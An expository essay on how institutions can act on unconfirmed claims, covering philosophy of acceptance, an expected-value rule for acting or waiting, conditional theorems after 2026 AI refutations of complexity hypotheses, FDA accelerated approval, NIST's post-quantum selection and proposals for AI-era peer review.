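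## Acting on a claim that may still be wrong

Scientists have to work from papers that might one day be retracted, because any paper might be. But they can decide how much time and money to risk on each one. For example, a scientist planning an Alzheimer's experiment in 2021 could have run a cheap test of the 2006 paper's main result before committing a five-year grant to it.

Provisional trust means relying on a claim for a stated purpose, at a stated level of confidence, with a plan for how to stop relying on it. It lets an institution act while the claim is still being validated and know in advance what it will have to undo if the claim is false.

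### Accepting a claim without believing it

People can provisionally trust a claim without believing it. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. On his account, belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, from an inkling to a feeling of certainty, while acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. *Mind and Supermind* quotes his definition, under which accepting a proposition means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think "in a particular context". For example, a defense lawyer can accept that a client is innocent when planning the trial while privately thinking the client is probably guilty.

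Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that it can be reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. A family building a house might budget for the builder's highest estimate, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster, but use the middle estimate when guessing the final bill.

Bas van Fraassen had already applied a similar distinction to science in *The Scientific Image* (1980). In his view, a scientist who accepts a theory commits to working with it but needs to believe only that it is right about what people can observe. He meant this to cover even the best-tested theories, whereas provisional trust applies only to claims that have not yet been confirmed or refuted.

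The distinction is useful to institutions because they can choose what to accept. A funder's staff may disagree about how likely a finding is to be true, and nobody can order them to agree. The funder can still treat the finding as true when choosing pilot studies and as unproven in all other decisions.

### Why researchers rely on work they cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that researchers have to trust one another. The main example was a physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data alone took about 50 person-years, and the authors had different specialties, so none of them could have done or checked all of the work. If knowing a result required personally having all the evidence for it, nobody would know this one. Hardwig concluded that people can know something because they have good reason to think that others have the evidence.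 In a later paper, Hardwig added that this depends on the others being honest as well as competent.

Mathematicians and computer scientists do the same. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), computer scientist Lance Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs, even after hearing the authors lecture on them. He writes that "sometimes you have to trust the authors", along with other people who have hopefully read the paper.

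Hardwig's argument works only if somebody in the chain has the evidence. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes a submission to SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, whose authors admitted that they had never read it. They had used language models to write all of it, to see whether it would get past the referees. A referee who trusted them would have been trusting people who had no reasons of their own to believe its claims. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer were low-quality and relied heavily on AI.

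A proof assistant can provide evidence that a theorem is correct even when no person has read through the proof. But someone still has to vouch for the samples and measurements behind a laboratory finding, so journal editors should ask who that is.

### How much evidence is enough

People who rely on an unsettled claim have to decide how much evidence to require. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot decide this without considering the harm an error would do:

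1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Judging how bad a mistake would be is an ethical judgment.
6. So scientists make ethical judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared two factory tests. One checks that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and the other checks that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Anyone would demand more confidence about the drug.

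Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas (2000) pointed out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take this risk throughout a study, including when they choose a threshold for statistical significance. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Suppose a chemical has a real effect 2.8 times as large as the study's standard error. The study will miss the effect about 20 percent of the time with the usual 5 percent threshold, and about 41 percent of the time with a 1 percent threshold. If the chemical causes cancer, those misses leave people exposed to it.

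### Should scientists just report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise. Suppose a test suggests that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but too weak to justify vaccinating children. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis then gives the doctor bad advice, and one who rejects it gives the vet bad advice. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable the hypothesis is and let each user decide.

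Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 percent, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Jeffrey's answer seems right about private confidence, which a scientist can have without deciding anything, but publishing a figure is a decision. Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, uses this difference to repair Rudner's reply.

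Douglas's stronger answer is that a reported probability already depends on earlier choices that the user can't see. The A-Lab's success count, for example, depended on whether a partly disordered crystal counted as the target compound. A battery company that received only the count could not have applied its own standard.

Jeffrey is still right that one verdict cannot serve every user. Researchers can meet both concerns by reporting a probability together with the choices that would change it most. Jeffrey conceded that physics textbooks don't print a probability next to Maxwell's equations. Readers don't need one there, because nobody is waiting for a verdict on the equations, but a probability is much more useful for a month-old claim.

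### A rule for acting or waiting

A user who has a probability can compare acting now with waiting for a verdict. The comparison needs five numbers:

- p is the probability that the claim is true.
- B is the gain from acting now if it is true.
- L is the loss from acting now if it is false.
- T is the number of years until a reliable verdict.
- d is the factor by which the gain shrinks each year. If it shrinks by 5 percent a year, d is 0.95.

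Acting now gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so the expected result is pB − (1 − p)L. A user who waits will act only if the claim is true, but by then the gain has shrunk to Bd^T, so the expected result of waiting is pBd^T. Acting now is better when

pB(1 − d^T) > (1 − p)L.

The left side is the expected cost of delay, and the right side is the expected cost of error.

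Suppose acting on a true claim now gains B = 100, each year of delay multiplies that gain by d = 0.95, and validation takes T = 5 years. Waiting for validation then shrinks the gain by about 22.6 percent. If the claim has a probability p = 0.95 of being true, the expected loss from waiting is about 21.5. A hospital that would lose 1,000 by adopting a false treatment has an expected loss from acting of 50, so it should wait. A funder that would lose only 300 has an expected loss from acting of 15, so it should act. Both decisions are right given the same evidence, as Rudner's argument implies.

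If p rises to 0.99, the loss from delay is about 22.4 and the hospital's expected loss from error falls to 10, so the hospital should now act too.

The hardest number to find is p. Jeffrey notes that many statisticians think no figure can be justified in some cases. Often a user doesn't need an exact figure and can instead work out how high p would have to be for acting now to break even. With the same B and d, the break-even values are:

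| Time until the verdict | Break-even p if L = 300 | Break-even p if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.995% | 99.999% |
| 1 year | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| 5 years | 93.0% | 97.8% |
| 20 years | 82.4% | 94.0% |
| Never | 75.0% | 90.9% |

The exact value of p matters only for claims near the break-even point. Only about half of the social science papers in the SCORE project replicated, so p for a new finding of that kind is far below 93 percent, and arguing over whether it is 50 or 60 percent is pointless. For a theorem that several independent kernels have accepted, p is well above the five-year break-even values.

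If a theorem already has Lean code, there is hardly ever a good reason to use it before running a Lean check, because a day's delay does almost no harm (first row of the table). Many obscure papers will never be checked (last row), so waiting for a check on those amounts to deciding not to use them.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a user either acts fully or not at all. Jeffrey's example is skating on a lake that may not have frozen hard enough, where a skater can't take only part of the risk. Institutions usually have more options. Suppose the hospital could get 40 percent of the gain, while risking 10 percent of the loss, by treating only the patients likely to benefit most, and could treat everyone else after a favorable verdict. At p = 0.95, delaying this smaller step gives up an expected gain of about 8.6, while the expected loss from error is 5. The hospital should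 therefore treat these patients now, even though it should wait before treating everyone.

The rule also assumes that the verdict is always right. Suppose instead that the verdict never rejects a true claim but catches only a fraction c of false ones, and that acting on a false claim later does as much harm as acting on it now. Waiting then avoids only part of the expected loss, so the right side of the rule becomes (1 − p)cL. For the hospital at p = 0.95, a five-year review is worth the delay only if it catches more than about 43 percent of false claims.

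The loss L can change too. It depends partly on how quickly a user can stop, which is why provisional trust includes a plan for withdrawal. If the hospital kept a list of everyone it treated and could switch them back at the first sign of trouble, L might fall from 1,000 to 400. The expected loss from error would then be 20, just below the 21.5 lost by delaying, and the hospital could act now.

No such plan can reduce irreversible harm. The rule also treats a small chance of a disaster as equivalent to a larger chance of a moderate loss, which is reasonable for a funder that makes hundreds of small grants but not for someone who might not survive the disaster. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the more cautious criterion of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Under this criterion, one would always wait, however high p is, because the worst result of acting is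 losing L and the worst result of waiting is gaining nothing. Jeffrey thought this far too pessimistic as a general policy but agreed that it suits some decisions, and admitted having no account of which ones. Decisions that could do severe, permanent harm seem the best candidates.

### How doubt builds up

A single claim with a 98 percent chance of being true may be safe enough to use. But if a conclusion needs ten independent claims to be true, each with a 98 percent chance, the chance that all ten are true is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. With 50 such claims, it is about 36 percent.

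Cohen's distinction explains why people overlook this. Someone who accepts ten claims must also accept any conclusion they can see follows from them. They don't have to believe it, though, because a person can reasonably be confident of each claim and still doubt a conclusion that depends on all ten. A laboratory that accepts one paper at a time can therefore end up relying on a conclusion that nobody there believes.

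Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent, and errors often have a common source. Suppose one AI model wrote all ten steps of an argument, and the only possible error is a misunderstood definition that would spoil every step. If the chance of that error is 2 percent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 98 percent, so the 82 percent obtained by multiplying is too low.

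Checks are less useful when they share a source of error, because referees with the same blind spot miss the same flaws. Kretschmer saw something like this at SODA, where the rules guarantee only that referees will read the abstract, the references and the first ten pages. Experts gave one paper positive scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. More referees who stopped at the same place would not have helped.

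Shared errors also make losses happen together. A funder with ten grants based on ten unrelated claims, each 98 percent likely to be true, will almost never lose more than one or two. If all ten grants depend on the same claim, the funder has a 2 percent chance of losing all ten.

### Theorems that state their assumptions

Mathematicians and computer scientists have a good way of keeping track of the unproved assumptions they rely on. A conditional theorem has the form "if H is true, then X is true", where H is an unproved hypothesis. The author proves that H implies X and tells readers that H is still open. Even someone who thinks H is false can prove such a theorem.

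When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, they also completed the proofs in papers that had assumed it. Nobody had to redo the work in those papers, and readers only had to check that each paper assumed the same hypothesis that had been proved.

That check takes some care because "Extended Riemann Hypothesis" can refer to two different hypotheses. Cook (2026), in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, uses the name for the third in a series of successive generalizations, which is still unproved. But Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists it as another name for the version about Dirichlet L-functions, which the November proof does cover. A result that is stated only as "assuming ERH" could therefore be settled or still conditional, depending on which version its author meant, so authors should write out the hypothesis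 in full.

#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Papers that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) had lost their support a month earlier. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver makes each variable true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition mentions three variables, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". Trying every combination of values for n variables takes up to 2^n attempts, which is about 10^30 for 100 variables.

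Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method can do much better. Under their exponential time hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant c greater than 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). A stronger version, SETH, covers puzzles with longer conditions. Under SETH, the time needed approaches 2^n as the conditions get longer.

Both hypotheses are false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that on October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so for any constant c > 0 the exponent eventually falls below cn. The algorithm works for conditions of any fixed length, which refutes SETH as well. OpenAI released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker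 bound that still refutes both.

Anthropic posted its own refutation, also with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. According to the repository page, humans understand "some parts" of the paper.

#### What happened to the results that assumed it

In February 2026, *Fine-Grained Complexity for Quantum Problems from Size-Preserving Circuit-to-Hamiltonian Constructions* (Chia, Hasegawa and colleagues) showed that a central problem in quantum physics takes ordinary computers close to 2^n time if SETH is true. It also proved a similar limit for quantum computers, assuming a quantum version of SETH. Eight months later the new algorithm refuted both assumptions, because a quantum computer can run it too.

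Their theorems are still correct, because each is only a claim about what follows from its assumption. But a theorem that starts from a false assumption gives no reason to believe or reject its conclusion, so the physics problem may be as hard as they thought. Fortnow makes the same point about all the results that relied on ETH or SETH.

Some assumptions are equivalent to the results that depend on them. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that solving it takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and had found 15 to 20 other problems that can be solved quickly if and only if 3SUM can. In October an internal Anthropic model found a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, so all of those problems can also be solved faster than researchers had assumed. Anyone who stops trusting a hypothesis needs to know whether a result merely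 followed from it or was equivalent to it.

How much a refutation matters also depends on what people used the refuted assumption for. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. A theorist who used ETH as a premise can no longer do so, but the algorithm changes nothing for an engineer who relied on ETH only as a sign that large 3-SAT puzzles are hard in practice. The 3SUM result makes little practical difference either, since it saves about 1.6 percent of the steps for a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors.

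Theorists can sometimes save part of a result by using a weaker assumption. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the assumption that 3-SAT needs time 2^(n^c) for some c between 0 and 1. If a fast conversion turns any 3-SAT instance with n variables into an instance of another problem of size 10n, the new lower bound also applies to that problem, with only the constants changed. Theorists can make this substitution because the original papers give the conversion as well as the conclusion. Some papers also work out what would follow if an assumption were false, such as *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (2018).

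#### Why several assumptions failed at once

Three assumptions were disproved within a month of each other: ETH, the 3SUM assumption, and a similar one about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. If each had a 5 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all three were false would have been 1 in 8,000.

The three conjectures were not independent, because people believed them for much the same reason. Gasarch had written down the case for each about two years earlier, and the main evidence was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. He had a further argument for the more famous conjecture that P and NP differ, which was that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. There was no comparable argument for the other three. Once AI systems could search for algorithms better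 than people could, the shared evidence became much weaker for all three at once.

According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's October release included a Lean proof of a fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof strengthened papers that had assumed the conjecture, in the same month that papers assuming ETH lost support. Because each author had named the assumption, readers could tell which papers each result affected.

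#### When the condition gets lost

A label on an uncertain claim helps only as long as people repeat it with the claim. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk published a result about computing edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. They showed that no algorithm can compute it much faster than the standard one unless SETH, an unproven conjecture, is false, and they put the words "unless SETH is false" in their title. Some press coverage dropped the condition and reported that improvement was impossible. Moshe Vardi, then editor of a leading computing magazine, complained about such coverage in 2016.

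In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow agreed that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like SETH, but expected no one to disprove them soon and thought slightly inaccurate stories were worth it if they got the public interested. That prediction held for ten years, but Vardi's complaint looks stronger now, because someone who read only the news story would not know the result depended on SETH and so would have no reason to reconsider it in October 2026.

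Laboratory scientists could label their assumptions in the same way, for example in the dependency maps that Celik and Al-Hashimi propose. The labels would be less useful than in mathematics, because a conditional theorem guarantees that X is true if H is, whereas an experiment that builds on a correct finding can still go wrong for other reasons.

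## Accepting a result in stages

The hospital weighing an unproven treatment did best by treating a few patients at once and the rest after a favorable verdict. Staged acceptance turns that compromise into a procedure in which each further piece of evidence opens further uses of a claim. It has five parts:

1. The stages a claim passes through.
2. The evidence that opens each stage.
3. The uses each stage permits.
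4. A deadline for the next piece of evidence.
5. A way back, meaning a procedure for ending those uses if the evidence is bad or never arrives.

The last two parts are the hardest to carry out, because someone has to withdraw a claim that people already depend on. Drug regulators have been trying to do this for more than 30 years.

### Selling a drug before the final trial

In 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began letting some drugs for serious diseases onto the market early. A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. Under accelerated approval, it can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company then sells the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial. The FDA grants full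 approval if the trial shows the benefit and can withdraw the approval if it doesn't. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) report in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that about 200 drugs are now on sale under accelerated approval.

The FDA has confirmed most accelerated approvals. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum, 2026) covers approvals from 1992 to 2025, excluding vaccines and gene therapies. The FDA had confirmed 60 percent of them, withdrawn 14 percent, and not yet decided on the other 26 percent. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, covers a broader set of 344 approvals up to the end of 2024, of which the FDA had confirmed 189 and withdrawn 45. In both counts, the FDA confirmed about 81 percent of the approvals it had decided on.

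The drugs still waiting for full approval may do worse. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted from accelerated to full. Conversion took a median of 2.15 years when the confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer, and 3.70 years when it didn't.

Only 34 of those 102 trials showed longer survival, partly because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses, which hides some of its benefit. But companies also confirmed one surrogate with another in more than half of accelerated approvals, according to Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*.

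Naci and colleagues also estimated the effects of early access on patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program for people aged 65 and older. From 2012 to 2020, about 179,000 of them received cancer drugs whose approval was still provisional. They gained about 76,000 years of life in total, and three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68 percent of that gain. About 17 percent of the patients took drugs for uses that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Medicare's additional spending was about $20.1 billion.

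Companies often missed their deadlines. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, found 104 approvals with unfinished trials. Of these, 35 had at least one overdue trial, and four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to rush a trial that could end its sales. Patients who can get the drug from their doctor also have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo.

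Withdrawal was also slow. Drugs approved from 1992 to 2001 and later withdrawn spent a median of 10.4 years on the market, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*.

Some drugs have stayed on sale without good evidence of a benefit. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought the drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10 percent of the normal level, but patients in the trials reached less than 1 percent. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, Elevidys, failed the main test in its confirmatory trial. The FDA still gave it full approval for patients who can walk, partly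 because families valued improvements on secondary measures, such as the time a child takes to stand up.

### The aducanumab case

Biogen tested its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in two large trials that measured patients' memory and daily functioning. The results conflicted, and the FDA's advisers voted against full approval. In June 2021 the FDA instead granted accelerated approval, because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. Three of the advisers resigned, and Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year.

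A surrogate is useful when nobody yet knows how patients will do. For aducanumab, direct evidence of how patients did already existed and was unconvincing, so the effect on plaques should have counted for much less. A staged procedure needs a rule that a claim that fails the test for a higher stage cannot then enter a lower one on weaker evidence.

The case also exposed a gap in the third part of staged acceptance. An accelerated approval requires less evidence than a full one but lets a company sell the drug just as widely and at any price. Medicare added a limit by deciding to pay for aducanumab only for patients in approved studies. The FDA had given Biogen until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial. But Biogen ended the trial and gave up the drug, and the approval ended in November 2024, according to IntuitionLabs.

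Congress reformed the program in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, companies must report progress every 180 days instead of every year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Companies have formally contested only three proposed withdrawals. The two before the reform took 11 and 30 months, and the one since then took seven.

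Starting the confirmatory trial early will probably help. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.78 years for cancer drugs whose confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 5.59 years for the others. Some of that gap may exist because companies start trials sooner for drugs they have more confidence in.

The reform left the default unchanged, so if nobody acts, the drug stays on sale. In the European Union, by contrast, a conditional approval lasts one year and the company has to apply to renew it, though renewal can become routine. The FDA can also skip the provisional stage. Researchers quoted in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* object that the agency sometimes grants cancer drugs full approval on surrogate evidence, which removes the requirement for a confirmatory trial.

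### Inviting attackers to break the candidates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) staged its choice of new encryption methods differently. A large quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet traffic, so in 2016 NIST asked cryptographers for replacements. It accepted 69 submissions in 2017, published them and invited anyone to attack them. It kept 26 for a second round in 2019 and 15 for a third in 2020, seven as finalists and eight as alternates. NIST announced its first four choices in July 2022 and published standards for three of them in August 2024.

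Nobody can prove that these methods are secure, so the main evidence for each one is that capable people have tried to break it and failed. Each round focused that effort on fewer candidates. The early rounds exposed many weak designs, but two candidates failed very late.

Rainbow was a method for digital signatures, which show that a message comes from its claimed sender. To forge a signature, an attacker had to solve a large set of quadratic equations, which the designer could solve easily using a secret structure hidden in them. Cryptographers had studied Rainbow since 2005, and it was one of three signature finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover the secret key for its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop.

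SIKE was a method for two people to agree on a secret key. Each person took a secret path through a network of elliptic curves and published where it ended, along with extra points that let the other person complete the calculation. In July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round for further study. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the extra points to recover a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, well before anyone proposed SIKE's design. Cryptographers had examined SIKE for years, but few knew that part of geometry.

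NIST's selections also reduced risk less than one might expect. In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein counted the submissions that had turned out to be less secure than required. They included nearly half of the original 69 and more than a third of those that NIST had advanced to the second round.

Even so, the late failures did little damage, because NIST had not yet told anyone to rely on Rainbow or SIKE. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they combined it with a conventional method, so an attacker had to break both. This is a good model for using an uncertain claim. The precaution matters especially in encryption, where the harm can't be fully undone. An eavesdropper who had recorded messages protected only by SIKE could read them once the attack became public.

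Here too, the provisional version was used only temporarily. Google's Chrome browser began using a draft of Kyber, one of the winning methods, in 2023. Small changes in the final standard made it incompatible with the draft, so Google switched Chrome to the final version in late 2024. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup, HQC, that depends on different mathematics, in case someone breaks the method based on Kyber.

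The NIST process took nearly eight years from the call for submissions to the first standards, and academics whom NIST did not pay did much of the checking. They had an incentive, since breaking a finalist establishes a cryptographer's reputation. Few researchers would gain as much by finding an error in one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

### Journals that split the decision to publish

Scientific journals have tried two forms of staging. In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the methods before the experiment. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results are. After the experiment, reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the conclusions fit the results. The psychologist Chris Chambers introduced the format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and hundreds of journals have since adopted it.

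Registered reports make public negative results that authors and journals would otherwise leave unpublished. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for registered reports, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

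Approving a plan doesn't show that the experiment will work. In the cancer replication project, most of the experiments that laboratories started needed changes to protocols that reviewers had approved. A well-run registered report also doesn't show that its finding will replicate. The format has no third stage for replication, so the finding enters the literature with the same standing as any other finding.

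If an AI system can finish a study that runs entirely on computers in an afternoon, an author can look at the results before submitting the plan. Registered reports are safest when the data do not exist yet or when someone else holds them until the journal has approved the plan.

eLife, a life sciences journal, tried the opposite order in January 2023. Its editors still choose which submissions to review, but the journal publishes every paper it reviews, along with the reviews and a short assessment. The assessment grades the importance of the findings, from "useful" to "landmark", and the strength of the evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional". A reader can therefore learn that a finding is important but that the evidence for it is incomplete. A conventional journal might have rejected the same paper, and another might have published it with no warning.

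eLife's authors can revise the paper and get a new assessment, but they don't have to. They can also declare a paper final while its evidence still carries the grade "incomplete", so a provisional verdict becomes permanent if nobody does more work. The grades have also proved hard to preserve outside the journal. Clarivate, the company that calculates journal impact factors, decided in 2024 to index only eLife papers whose evidence rates at least "solid", and eLife lost its impact factor. That turned a six-point scale back into a yes-or-no decision.

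### Proposals for AI-era research

In 2026, several people proposed new procedures because they expect AI to produce more work than journals can review. The proposals differ most in who would do the checking and who would pay for it.

*Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (Texas A&M, 2026) describes Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson's proposal to reduce reviewers' workload. AI would review simpler studies, such as one-time surveys and systematic reviews, while people would review experiments, long-running studies and meta-analyses. Journals would label the AI-reviewed papers as such or publish them in a companion journal. Each journal would run a closed AI system that does not keep or train on manuscripts. People would re-review a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers, and the journal would use any disagreements to adjust the system.

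The main objection is that the simplest studies can have serious consequences. Doctors rely on systematic reviews to choose treatments, and an error in one can affect more patients than an error in an experiment. The audits would also need to be large. If 2 percent of AI-reviewed papers had a serious error, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 36 percent of the time. It would make more sense to focus audits on the papers where an error could do the most harm.

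Zong and Zhang would draw on the checking that researchers already do. Someone who tests a lemma or runs a paper's code usually keeps the result private. Under their proposal for a community verification layer, that person would attach a signed or pseudonymous record to the exact claim and version they checked, and others could cite the record as a research output. Checkers would give their own judgment before seeing anyone else's. To direct experts to the claims that most need them, Zong and Zhang suggest this priority score:

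(fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) ÷ expected cost

Fit is how well the checker's skills suit the task, independence is how little the checker shares with the authors or earlier checkers, and marginal gain is how much this kind of check would add. Suppose a famous claim has a value of 10, an uncertainty of 0.05 and a neglectedness of 0.2, while an obscure claim scores 2, 0.5 and 1 on the same measures. If everything else is equal, the famous claim gets 0.1 and the obscure one gets 1, so an expert should check the obscure claim first, although most experts left to choose for themselves would probably start with the famous one.

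The contributors would receive credit, and a consortium would confirm their identities and enforce the rules. Zong and Zhang don't say who would fund it. They acknowledge that people could flood the system with worthless papers, and that even the label "unverified" might make a paper look respectable. People could also flood the system with worthless checks, since an AI system can write "I audited these parts" as easily as it can write a paper.

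Ma would have authors do more of the work by supplying a "blueprint" with each paper. This is a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a reviewer could test one link without reconstructing the whole argument. It saves time overall only if enough people use it. If a blueprint took 20 hours to make and saved each checker three, seven people would have to use it before it saved more time than it took, and many papers never get that many careful readers. An author could also have AI produce a tidy blueprint for a bad argument, though the bad link should then be easier to find.

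The mathematician Marco Trombetti built ProofForum, a public site where people post AI-generated proofs and volunteers find gaps, repair them, explain the ideas or certify the result. Trombetti (2026) writes in *ProofForum* that a result could gain "collective mathematical confidence" this way. The site would also record failed attempts, so that several groups don't pay for the same computation. Trombetti has posted AI-written solutions to open problems in group theory without checking every detail, partly to see whether other people will check them.

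ProofForum relies on volunteers, who checked the Riemann hypothesis within a day but may never look at an obscure problem in group theory. It would still be useful as an archive, as long as readers don't assume a result has been checked just because nobody has reported an error.

### Whether journals should remain the gatekeepers

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) calls on mathematical organizations to insist that results appear in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement. Organizations might also require people to describe the central arguments of an automated proof, or to verify it formally "when appropriate". Human authors would remain responsible for correctness. These rules would add work for authors and referees. The declaration also urges governments and funders to pay for public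 computing and for research laboratories independent of industry. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

The rules cannot bind a company that publishes its own papers, as OpenAI does. In June 2026, the mathematician David Bachman raised a deeper objection in *The Leiden Declaration*, that the declaration has no answer for a formally verified proof that no person can understand. Bachman's hypothetical example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis 10 billion lines long. Five months later, there was a real proof of this kind, with 17 million lines. Refusing to use it would have protected nobody from error, while treating it like an ordinary paper would have required a referee to read it. Staged acceptance avoids both problems by letting people use the theorem while the explanation is still missing.

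Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, argues that mathematicians no longer need journals at all. The argument goes through five functions of a journal:

- **Making results available:** preprint servers already do this.
- **Establishing who was first:** preprint servers do this too.
- **Checking correctness:** many referees only skim, and Goldman now trusts an AI audit more than a human one.
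- **Choosing what deserves attention:** specialists usually hear about important papers long before publication. The median time from submission to acceptance was 12 to 17 months at four journals that Goldman cites.
- **Marking quality for hiring and promotion:** journals still do this, but Goldman thinks they do it badly.

Goldman would use preprint servers for papers that people have digested and a separate repository for raw AI output. French public research spends about €78 million a year on journal subscriptions across all fields, money that could pay for AI tools instead.

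The argument is strongest for mathematics, where a proof assistant can replace much of what referees do. It's weaker for laboratory science, where an editor can demand raw data and retract a paper, though often too slowly. Goldman offers no replacement for the way hiring committees use journals, and admits to having "no clue" how to change it. If journals closed before that changed, committees might judge applicants by their university or fame instead, which would be worse for unknown researchers.

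### One scheme applied to three claims

None of the proposals fully specifies all five parts of staged acceptance. A scheme that does can still be simple, as long as it has a separate approval for each use of a result. A single sequence of stages would not work for a theorem that is certainly true but that nobody can explain, because the theorem would be at the last stage for some uses and at the first for others.

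| Use | Computer-checked theorem without a readable proof | AI-written proof without Lean code | AI-proposed drug target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for errors and running cheap tests | Now | Now | Now |
| Building research on it | Now | Now, as a stated assumption | Now, with a spending limit |
| Treating it as established | Now | After a formal proof or several complete readings | After independent replication, and then only for the effect tested |
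| Teaching why it holds | After someone can explain the proof | After the complete readings | After experiments establish the mechanism |
| Giving credit for the ideas | After experts trace them to their sources | After experts trace them to their sources | After a search of earlier work |
| Giving a drug to patients | Does not apply | Does not apply | In trials after safety tests, on sale after trials |

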